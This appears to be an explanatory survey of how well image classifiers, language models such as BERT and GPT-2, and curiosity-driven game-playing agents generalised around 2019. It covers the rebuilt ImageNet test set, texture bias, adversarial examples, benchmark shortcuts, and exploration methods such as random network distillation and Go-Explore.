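A program that has learned to recognise objects should do about as well on new photographs as on old ones of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by making a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs. They took photographs from Flickr that had gone online in the same period as the originals, and gave online workers nearly the same instructions as for the original set.

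Every network did worse on the new set, by 11 to 14 points in most cases. The best network's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. With a sample of 10,000 photographs, chance would explain a difference of only about one point.

The obvious suspicion was that researchers had tuned their networks to the old test photographs over the years. In that case, newer networks should have gained less on the new set than on the old one. They gained slightly more:

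new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a network that scored 70% on the old set would score 57.5% on the new one, and a network that scored 80% would score 68.6%. The ranking of the networks hardly changed. Years of competition had produced real improvements, but every network did worse on new photographs than its old score suggested.

Recht and colleagues then looked at how they had chosen the photographs. Workers had seen 48 candidates at a time and picked out those that showed a given object. The share of workers who picked a photograph is a rough measure of how clearly it shows the object. The researchers built three test sets from photographs with different shares and checked all the labels by hand.

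| Test set | Average share of workers who picked each photograph | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% for every photograph | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Most often picked | 93% | +2.1 points |

The average share for the original photographs was 71%. A seemingly minor decision about which correct photographs to include could therefore change the score by 14 points, about as much as the difference between the weakest and strongest networks developed after AlexNet.

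Accuracy fell surprisingly far on the first set, which workers had found about as clear as the original. Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that, with only about ten workers judging each photograph, some unclear pictures were rated clear by luck, so this set was harder than it looked. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

### Ordinary objects in unusual positions

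People tend to photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a sensible place. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to remove these habits from test images. They paid 5,982 online workers to photograph objects in their homes. A phone app gave each worker a random room, camera angle and rotation, and used an on-screen box to show how to hold the object. The researchers checked about 96,000 photographs and kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of household object.

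ImageNet includes 113 of these categories, so networks trained on ImageNet could be tested on them without further training. Six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on this test than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better than the older ones, but the gap remained large.

In some ways ObjectNet's photographs were easier than ImageNet's, because the object was usually in the middle and rarely hidden. Further training on some of the ObjectNet photographs helped only slightly, so their unfamiliar style does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy.

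*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) raised a fair objection to the size of the gap. The networks had to label whole scenes, which often included other objects, and they might have done better on pictures cropped to the object being tested. The collection is also biased toward indoor objects that are safe and easy to move. Barbu and colleagues acknowledged that a few of the angles were difficult for people as well.

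### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied what networks used to recognise objects. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks both had to choose one of 16 categories. The people saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by visual noise to limit further processing, which made the comparison fairer to the networks.

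When an image combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, networks mostly went by texture. A typical network classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, chose the shape 22.1% of the time, and AlexNet had the highest rate among the networks, at 42.9%.

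A network that could only examine patches of 9×9 pixels, too small to show most objects' overall shape, still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Russakovsky and colleagues had seen a hint in 2014 that programs relied on texture, when they found that programs did worse on objects without any.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. The network limited to small patches reached only 10.0% accuracy on this version. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape in 81% of its decisions. It also handled most kinds of distortion better than one trained on the originals, though not blurring. Training on both versions and then on the originals alone raised ImageNet accuracy slightly, from 76.1% to 76.7%.

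This suggests that the networks preferred texture because of what they saw in training. Hermann and Chen (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached the same conclusion in a different way. Networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture when shape helped them classify the training pictures. One cause of the preference was the common practice of training on random crops, which can cut away much of an object's outline. Networks trained with gentler cropping and some added blur, noise and colour changes classified by shape most of the time.

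### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers could be fooled by adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly to make a network mislabel them. An attacker keeps the network's trained weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase its error. A person may see no difference between the original and the altered picture. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning*, a talk from around 2019, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed attacks on systems that read road signs, faces and medical images.

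Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these failures, which many researchers had regarded as a kind of glitch, occur because networks pick up real patterns that people cannot see. They defined a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst small change allowed to each picture. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

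To test the idea, they altered each training picture just enough for an existing network to classify it in a different category, then labelled it with that category. A picture of a dog might still look exactly like a dog but have the label "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal ones.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 (ten categories of small pictures) | Simplified ImageNet |
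|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get about 10% of CIFAR-10 images right. The last row is especially convincing because if every dog in training is labelled "cat", a network that relies on visible shapes should call real dogs cats. The network was often right, so it must have learned from the invisible changes. This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns.

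Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that this explains every case. They cited adversarial examples built by Preetum Nakkiran that contain no useful pattern, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats such cases as blind spots in one network. Researchers also disagree about the hidden features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many may be linked to things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that truly useful features should also let a network learn good general descriptions of images. But the experiment with wrong labels shows that high accuracy on normal pictures can come partly from patterns that no person would use.

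### Harder pictures or shortcuts?

The networks may have scored lower on new tests because the new pictures were harder. Or they may have relied on shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training pictures but have little to do with what makes something a chair or a cat. For example, a network might identify a cow by the grass behind it. Researchers found similar shortcuts in tests of language.

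The rebuilt ImageNet test mostly supports the first reading. Accuracy recovered when the researchers chose clearer photographs, and scores fell in a regular way across all the networks. Recht and colleagues showed that a simple model could produce this pattern. In the model, a network's chance of a right answer depends only on its skill minus the picture's difficulty, so making the whole test harder lowers every score but keeps the networks in the same order. They offered this as an illustration and did not claim to have shown why the scores fell.

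One of their checks complicates this reading. On the CIFAR-10 pictures that were hardest for networks, people did about as well with the new ones as with the old. The new pictures were harder only for the machines, so difficulty may depend on which cues a network has learned to use.

ObjectNet is better evidence that networks rely on shortcuts, because it was designed to break the usual links between an object and its background, angle and position. The size of the drop in accuracy is less certain because of the objection about cluttered scenes. The texture experiments are stronger evidence still. Every picture contained both shape and texture cues, and the networks consistently relied on texture, which people ignored, so the result did not depend on one set of photographs being harder than another.

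Adversarial examples also show that networks rely on cues people do not use, but they do little to explain ordinary drops in accuracy. The changes to the images have to be finely tuned, and random changes affect networks much less. A CIFAR-10 network made resistant to adversarial attacks lost as much accuracy on the new test set as its score on the old one predicted.

### What happened to these weaknesses

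Wider training data has reduced several of these weaknesses. In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It matched a standard ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels, and scored more than twice as high on ObjectNet. In 2023 Google researchers reported that a very large network chose shape over texture 87% of the time on the pictures from the Geirhos experiment, fairly close to the human figure of about 96%. These results fit Hermann and Chen's view that much of the difference between people and networks came from the data. The scores of 2018 and 2019 are therefore a poor guide to the abilities of later systems.

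Unusual angles remained a problem for longer. *Objaverse* (2022) used computer models of objects to produce pictures from any direction, and found that classifiers were much less accurate when they saw objects from unfamiliar sides. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) used EfficientNet to help choose its test pictures. An earlier comparison of 37 networks had found EfficientNet to be the best openly available one at this task. It could name the chosen objects when they were upright, but misidentified them in some rotations. Work on texture has also continued. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) proposes another way to make convolutional networks rely more on shape.

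## Did language models already fit the picture in 2019?

Ordinary text, unlike ImageNet's photographs, needs no labelling, because a training program can hide a word and use it as the right answer. By 2019 Google and OpenAI had trained networks on billions of words this way. These language models did not fit the picture of machines that excel at one task and fail at everything else. Some adapted quickly to many tasks, and one could attempt tasks it had never trained for, although it did most of them badly.

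Language models were easy to overlook in 2019. The only language tasks in the AI Index's list of human-level milestones are a quiz show, speech recognition and translation. The chapter containing the list does not mention GPT-2, the OpenAI model from which later general-purpose systems developed.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained Google's BERT in two stages (*BERT*, 2018). The first, called pre-training, used 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The training program picked 15% of the words or word pieces at random and usually replaced them with a blank, and BERT had to predict the originals. It also had to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text.

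Filling in blanks in text is a training exercise, and a network that does it well picks up grammar and some facts about the world. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of knowing that a tuba is too large for most backpacks.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, researchers added a small output layer and trained the whole network on labelled examples for one task. This took at most an hour on a single Google cloud processor. Each task needed its own fine-tuned copy of BERT, but all copies started from the same pre-trained weights.

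BERT is a Transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A Transformer represents each word as a list of numbers. Each layer updates the list for a word using a weighted average of the lists for other words in the passage, and the network calculates those weightings from the words. For example, in "He nailed boards across the windows", "nailed" can affect how the network represents "boards", which would mean something else in "room and board".

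Google's T5, from October 2019, was also a Transformer. It had 11 billion weights, compared with 340 million in the larger version of BERT. Google pre-trained it on about 750 gigabytes of cleaned-up web pages. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes how the training program replaced groups of words with placeholders for T5 to fill in.

T5 treated every task as turning one text into another. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", it learned to produce "Das ist gut." It classified a sentence by writing the name of the category, and it could also write a numerical score as text. The same network and training procedure therefore worked for translating, summarizing and answering questions, without a new output layer for each.

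### The benchmark record

In 2018, a group of researchers released GLUE, a set of nine tests of language understanding. A program had to judge, for example, whether a sentence was grammatical or whether two questions meant the same thing. Progress was so fast that the same group released a harder set, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. The table shows leading scores on both.

| Date | Benchmark | Leading score | Human baseline |
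|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, at launch | GLUE | 70.0 | 87.1 |
| October 2018 | GLUE | 80.5 (BERT) | 87.1 |
| May 2019 | GLUE | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| July 2019 | GLUE | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| May 2019, at launch | SuperGLUE | 71.5 (BERT with extra training) | 89.8 |
| October 2019 | SuperGLUE | 88.9 (T5) | 89.8 |

Machines passed the human baseline on GLUE in June 2019, according to the AI Index. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, set that baseline with non-expert online workers. They gave the workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then took the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test questions. On questions where all five agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, so vague instructions and unclear questions had probably lowered the human score.

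BERT also trained on far more examples of each task, including 364,000 labelled pairs for recognising matching questions. When Nangia and Bowman limited it to 500 training examples per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5. Pre-training had reduced the number of labelled examples a network needed, but people could still learn a task from far fewer.

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) tested programs on tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but existing programs could not. In one item, someone's body casts a shadow over the grass, and the program has to choose whether this happened because the sun was rising or because the grass had been cut. People got every question of this kind right, while the best BERT-based system got 73.8%.

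Wang and colleagues thought the gaps would be hard to close and expected significant progress to require substantial innovation. Within five months, T5 had closed nearly all of the overall gap. Raffel and colleagues had systematically compared existing techniques, then combined the best of them in a much larger network. They wrote that their goal was not to propose new methods.

The forecasting site Metaculus asked the public how likely it was that a single model would average at least 90% on SuperGLUE by May 2020, and the median answer was a 90% chance. This was slightly too optimistic, since models only reached that level around the beginning of 2021.

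Programs did worse on school science. By September 2019 the top scores on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge were 85.4% on the easier two-thirds of the questions and 67.7% on the rest. Guessing among four answers would score about 25%, so the best systems had clearly learned something useful.

Later critics questioned the comparison between machines and people. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that the human baseline had dropped to eighth place on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE. But on several SuperGLUE tasks, people had answered only 100 sampled questions, while machines answered the full test. Some official answers were also doubtful. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that washing your hair with it is bad.

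### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Researchers had already found in 2019 that programs could score well on language tests without understanding the sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, in which a program reads one sentence and decides whether a second must be true. They suspected that networks were using three shortcuts, which would lead to the following mistakes.

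| Shortcut: accept the second sentence if... | First sentence | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| all its words appear in the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| its words appear together, in the same order | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| it forms a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

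These shortcuts usually work. In MNLI, the training collection McCoy and colleagues examined, 2,158 examples supported the first shortcut and 261 contradicted it. They therefore wrote templates that generated 30,000 new sentence pairs, half of which contradicted a shortcut. They tested four networks trained on MNLI, including the smaller version of BERT.

BERT had scored about 84% on MNLI's own test, which is also part of GLUE. On the new pairs, all four networks were nearly always right when a shortcut gave the correct answer. When it did not, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT was wrong every time the second sentence only swapped the two people in the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Online workers scored only 76% on the new pairs, but they did about equally well whether or not the shortcuts worked.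 Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, and BERT did very well on the test. Part of the improvement may have come from learning the templates. When they left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT handled some of them correctly and failed completely on others. But BERT had previously done well on grammar tests that require telling subjects from objects. It probably had the information it needed, but the MNLI examples had rarely required it to use that information.

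Niven and Kao (2019) found an even more extreme case in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. In their test, a program reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct statement is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

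BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao then removed the claim and the reason, leaving only the two statements, with no argument to understand. BERT still scored 71%, because certain words appeared more often in correct statements. In 64% of the questions, only one statement contained "not", and choosing that statement was right 61% of the time.

To remove these clues, they added a copy of each question with the opposite claim. When the claim is changed to say that Google is a harmful monopoly, the other statement becomes the right answer, so each statement is right once and wrong once. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%, the same as guessing. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, had concluded from weaker programs' failures that the test could not be solved by looking at the words alone,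 but BERT was good enough at finding patterns to disprove this.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. Their conclusion is convincing for their test, which had only 1,210 training examples, but it does not show what BERT could have learned from better data. Together the two studies are strong evidence that high scores on such tests exaggerated how well these models understood language.

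Sam Bowman, whose group at New York University developed GLUE and SuperGLUE, agreed that the scores could mislead. He told the AI Index that researchers were solving hard test tasks about as fast as they could invent them, but had not solved language understanding "in any satisfying way". He said they could see clear weaknesses in the models but had no fair way to measure them.

### GPT-2 and tasks without training

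OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) suggested that training systems on one task at a time was a major reason why they generalised poorly. The researchers trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word or word piece, then tested it on other tasks without changing its weights, which is called zero-shot use.

The model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying its predictions for each word w:

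p(text) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ given w₁) × p(w₃ given w₁ and w₂) × …

Training raises the probability the model assigns to the words that actually come next. To write, the model picks a next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

Learning to predict text can teach a model a task because people often demonstrate tasks in ordinary writing. One web page in the training text quotes a man who dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". Predicting "parfum" requires some knowledge of French. A user could then request a task by writing text that the answer would naturally follow. To get a summary, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) after an article. To get a translation, they gave GPT-2 a few pairs of English and French sentences, then an English sentence to translate.

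GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and learned from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. It beat the previous best results on seven of eight word-prediction tests, but its results on other tasks varied widely.

| Task | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a passage | 63.2% | 59.2% for the best earlier system |
| Work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% | About 7 points above the best earlier system |
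| Answer questions about a document | 55 | 89 for people |
| Summarise news articles | 21.4 | 21.0 for three sentences picked at random |
| Translate French into English | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without translated pairs |
| Answer factual questions from memory | 4.1% | 30–50% for systems that could look up documents |

The scores without percentage signs measure how closely the wording matches human answers. On questions about documents, GPT-2 equalled or beat three of four basic systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. It also used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the document. But it had not trained on the test's own examples, so it could not have learned clues specific to that collection, as BERT had in Niven and Kao's study.

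On average, 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in common word-prediction tests also appeared in GPT-2's training text, so the model could have memorised parts of the tests. Radford and colleagues found that such overlap gave a small but consistent advantage, too small to explain the main results.

GPT-2's makers were surprised that it could translate any French, because they had filtered out non-English pages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. It translated poorly, and from English into French it did slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. But its makers had not prepared it to translate, and attempting tasks without specific preparation is part of what distinguishes general intelligence from narrow AI. In this respect GPT-2 was less narrow than AlphaZero, though it was far less competent at nearly everything it attempted than AlphaZero was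 at board games.

### The step to general-purpose systems

Radford and colleagues had trained four sizes of the model and found that larger ones generally did better. Even the largest had not learned all it could from its training text, which suggested that more computing and more weights would help further.

OpenAI tested this in 2020 with GPT-3, which had a similar design to GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many weights, 175 billion in all. GPT-3 could often learn a task from a few examples in the user's text, without further training. With 32 examples per task, it scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, slightly above a standard fine-tuned BERT's 69.0 but well below T5. OpenAI then trained similar models on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of the models' replies, which led to ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. Leading general-purpose systems in 2026 still begin with pre-training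 on large amounts of text, although their makers add much more training afterwards.

Benchmark scores were a poor guide to this change. Declerck and colleagues cite tests in which ChatGPT, without training on the specific tasks, was on average 25% worse than specialised systems. It scored only 58% on a type of causal question that people always answered correctly. But ChatGPT could attempt all of the specialised systems' tests and many other tasks.

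A few people in 2019 saw that language models might lead to more general systems. Radford and colleagues described existing systems as narrow experts and hoped to build more general ones, eventually without labelling data for each task. They said their findings suggested a promising path toward systems that learn tasks from examples in ordinary text. The same month, the blogger Scott Alexander published an essay titled *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*. Neither was a firm forecast of what followed, and Radford and colleagues considered GPT-2's zero-shot performance "still far from use-able". People already disagreed about whether making such models larger would be enough.

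## Could a machine be curious?

GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had written and other people had recommended, whereas young children choose much of their own data by picking things up, dropping them and taking them apart to see what happens. By 2019 some AI researchers were trying to get programs to explore in a similar way by rewarding them for reaching situations they had failed to predict.

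### How children explore

In the 2019 Smithsonian magazine essay *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik wrote that children actively seek information through play, while AI systems passively take in data. She added that people have already sorted much of that data. Someone who posts a picture of a cat online has usually chosen one that looks like a typical cat, which helps a network trained on such pictures. She suggested that building curiosity into machines might help them learn more widely.

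Gopnik's laboratory studies children with a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects are placed on it. After seeing that two red blocks worked and a green-and-yellow pair did not, 18-month-olds realised that the objects had to match, and then chose two objects of the same shape. Learning this from one or two examples is impressive, but adults had chosen the examples, so the experiment tests inference more than curiosity.

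Stahl and Feigenson tested curiosity more directly in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (2015). They showed 110 infants, all 11 months old, either an event that seemed physically impossible or a nearly identical one that seemed possible. Infants explored an object more, and learned about it more effectively, if it had seemed to behave impossibly. Stahl told Smithsonian magazine that infants banged a toy car that had seemed to pass through a wall, and picked up and dropped one that had seemed to roll over a gap without falling. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a similar result from Sim and Xu, who showed 13-month-olds boxes of balls in many colours. The infants spent more time reaching into a box if an experimenter had drawn balls of only one colour from it, apparently at random.

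Stahl described this as hypothesis testing, much like a scientist's. *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* offers a simpler explanation for this kind of behaviour. Surprise may make infants try more actions of every sort, and over time they keep the informative ones. A general increase in activity would not explain why infants banged one toy and dropped the other, but habits formed earlier might. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, researchers also disagree about whether infants look longer at impossible events only because those events are visually distinctive. Visual differences alone would not easily explain the banging and dropping.

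On either account, infants pay extra attention to things they failed to predict. A programmer can turn that tendency into a number.

### Surprise as a reward

An intrinsic reward is one that a program, or agent, computes for itself instead of getting it from the task. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using prediction errors this way in 1991. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gave the idea its first large test, using this reward:

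intrinsic reward = −log p(next features | present features, action)

One network computes numbers, called features, from the screen. A second network, the predictor, takes the current features and the agent's action and assigns a probability p to what comes next. The agent's reward is −log p, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2. An event with a probability of 1/2 gives a reward of 1 bit, an event with a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits, and a certain event gives none. The predictor trains on everything the agent sees, so familiar events become more probable and give less reward, and the agent gets more reward by going somewhere new. In practice, the researchers used the squared difference between the predicted and actual features as the reward, which has much the same effect.

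The choice of features made a large difference. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every game, probably because small, irrelevant details accounted for most of the error. Features from a network with random, untrained weights did surprisingly well. The researchers also trained a network to infer the action taken between two successive screens. This favored features that represented what the agent could control and left out the rest.

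"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" tested agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., simulated robots and mazes. The agents never received the score during training. They also got no signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, an agent can score highly just by trying to stay alive. The curious agents mostly avoided dying anyway, since death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

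Agents using the trained features outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and those using random features did so in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies eventually became so long that the game software broke down.

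Burda and colleagues suggested that these results partly reflect how people design games. Designers lead players onward by putting new scenes and challenges behind each obstacle, and they often award points for reaching them, so an agent that looks for novelty also collects points. In Breakout, hitting bricks earns points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. Where points and novelty did not go together, curiosity could be useless or harmful. The researchers cite Atlantis and Ice Hockey as games in which the agents did badly.

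A random player is also a weak baseline, since pressing buttons at random scores little or nothing in many Atari games. The 75% figure therefore does not mean that the curious agents played three-quarters of the games well, although in some games they scored about as much as agents trained to maximize the score.

The agents' learning carried over only partly to new situations. Training on Mario's first level helped them explore the second. It helped less on the third, where the colours changed from day to night, and agents with random features gained nothing there.

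A maze experiment provided better evidence that curiosity can be useful. The maze had nine rooms, and the only external reward was in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it. Agents that also received the intrinsic reward usually learned to reach the goal every time.

### The noisy television

A weakness of rewarding surprise is that an agent can keep earning rewards from random events it can never learn to predict. Suppose an agent finds a television that shows one of eight pictures at random whenever it presses a button. The best possible prediction gives each picture a probability of 1/8, so every press earns 3 bits of surprise, however long the agent has watched. The agent can learn to predict the room next door. The table uses made-up probabilities to show how the rewards change over time.

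| Press or visit | Surprise from television | Probability predicted for what is in the room | Surprise from room | Improvement since last visit to room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 3 bits | – |
| 2 | 3 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | 3 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 4 | 3 bits | 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 0.85 bits |
| 100 | 3 bits | almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

After 100 presses the television has produced 300 bits of surprise, while 100 visits to the room have produced little more than 6. An agent that maximises surprise will stay in front of the television, although it has nothing left to learn there. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

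Burda and colleagues put such a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, but in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. The researchers had not noticed the problem in their games, but warned that it can arise without true randomness, because a predictor that is too simple or lacks important information will also keep making errors.

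One remedy is to reward improvement in prediction instead of surprise. The agent would get no reward for watching the television, because its predictions would never improve, but it would be rewarded for exploring the room until it had learned it. This seems closer to human curiosity, since people soon tire of watching static. Schmidhuber also proposed a version of this in 1991, but measuring improvement takes a lot of computing, so the method was hard to use on a large scale.

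### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard test of exploration was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards are rare and hard to reach, or "sparse". The player explores underground rooms, collecting keys and avoiding skulls and other dangers. According to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a random player picks up the first key once in several hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once in several million. By 2018 ordinary reinforcement learning could reach about 2,500 points given enough practice, while the average human score was 4,753.

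An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next screen did much worse, averaging 400 points. The researchers used a version of the game that sometimes repeats the player's last action at random, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence. Near the boundary between two rooms, the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so it kept moving back and forth to collect the reward for surprise. This was the noisy-television problem occurring within the game itself.

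Random network distillation avoids this by changing what the agent has to predict. It uses two networks that take the current screen as input. The first, called the target, has random weights that never change, so it turns each screen into a fixed but meaningless set of numbers. The second learns to predict the target's output, training only on screens the agent has visited. Its error is small on screens like those it has seen often and larger on unfamiliar ones, and the agent receives this error as its intrinsic reward.

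The target always gives the same output for a given screen, so the second network can always learn it. With the eight-picture television, its error would shrink for all eight pictures and the reward would fade. A television that never repeated a picture might remain attractive for longer, because the method rewards unfamiliar screens whether or not they contain anything worth learning.

Without using the game's score, agents trained this way consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. When the researchers combined the intrinsic reward with the score, the agents averaged 8,152 points, well above the human average. Training took almost two billion frames, or about a year of continuous play. One agent trained with different settings visited all 24 rooms and completed the level once.

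The method did much worse at anything that required long-term planning. The last room on the level lies behind two locked doors. There are six doors but only four keys, and each key works once, so the player has to give up an immediate reward by leaving two easier doors shut and saving the keys for the last two. The agents did this only rarely, by luck. Burda and colleagues concluded that their method could explore the immediate effects of an action but not plans that depend on a series of distant decisions.

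Once the agents had collected the points they could get reliably, they often spent their time jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. The researchers suggested that these dangerous moments still earned a reward because they were rare in the agents' experience.

In Pitfall, a jungle game with even sparser rewards, random network distillation scored −3, compared with 6,464 for the average person. Pitfall has only 32 rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many actions lose points, so some agents had learned to stand still.

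### Remembering where to explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, argued that curious agents failed for two reasons, which they called detachment and derailment.

Detachment means losing track of a promising place. An agent that starts between two mazes might explore half of the western one, then wander into the eastern one by chance. By the time it has finished the eastern maze, it may have forgotten how to get back to where it left off. It will also have used up the intrinsic reward along the first half of the western maze, so no reward will lead it back that way.

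Derailment happens when an agent fails to get back to a place it is still trying to reach. Agents usually explore by adding random actions to what they already do, and these can ruin a difficult route. If a route needs 300 exact actions and the agent replaces 1% of its actions at random, it will complete the route unchanged only about 5% of the time.

Go-Explore prevents detachment by keeping an archive of places it has reached and how it got there. It shrinks each screen to a grey image 11 pixels wide and 8 high, and treats screens that look the same at this size as one place. It then picks a place from the archive, usually favouring those it has visited less. To prevent derailment, it returns there without random actions, then explores by pressing buttons at random for 100 steps. It adds any new places to the archive. This stage uses no neural network.

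The result is a list of button presses that works only if the game behaves exactly as before. A second stage therefore trains a network to play reliably when the game's timing and the player's actions vary. Training starts near the end of a successful run, where the reward is close, and moves the starting point back as the network improves.

The trained networks averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best and more than the 34,900 that human experts averaged. When the researchers gave the exploration stage information specific to the game, including the player's position, the room and level, and the keys held, the average rose to 666,474. On Pitfall, the method found no points without similar information and averaged 59,494 with it. Much of this success therefore came from people deciding which differences between screens mattered.

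Critics also objected that Go-Explore returned to places by saving the state of the game and restoring it later, and that the game responded identically every time while it explored. Most competing methods had to cope with chance events throughout training. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that engineers often train robots in simulators, which they can also reset, and that what matters is whether the finished program works under realistic conditions. But they limited their claims to problems where this kind of training is allowed. They also warned that a program that can replay traffic exactly may find a lucky path across a busy road and never learn to use a bridge.

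Two years later, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) answered much of the objection in *First return, then explore*. They trained a network to return to chosen places by playing, without restoring a saved game, and chance events affected it throughout training. The table compares the methods' average scores.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 4,753 | 6,464 |
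| Reinforcement learning without curiosity | 2,497 | 0 |
| Surprise at the next screen | 400 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | −3 |
| Go-Explore, 2019 | 43,763 | No points found |
| Go-Explore with game information, 2019 | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Go-Explore, 2021 | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with game information, 2021 | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore with game information but no resets, 2021 | 97,728 | 20,093 |

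Go-Explore could beat average human scores without resetting the game to saved states, though such resets had accounted for a large part of its highest scores. The version without resets still relied on game information. It sometimes explored with its trained network instead of pressing random buttons, which uncovered over four times as many new places as random presses did.

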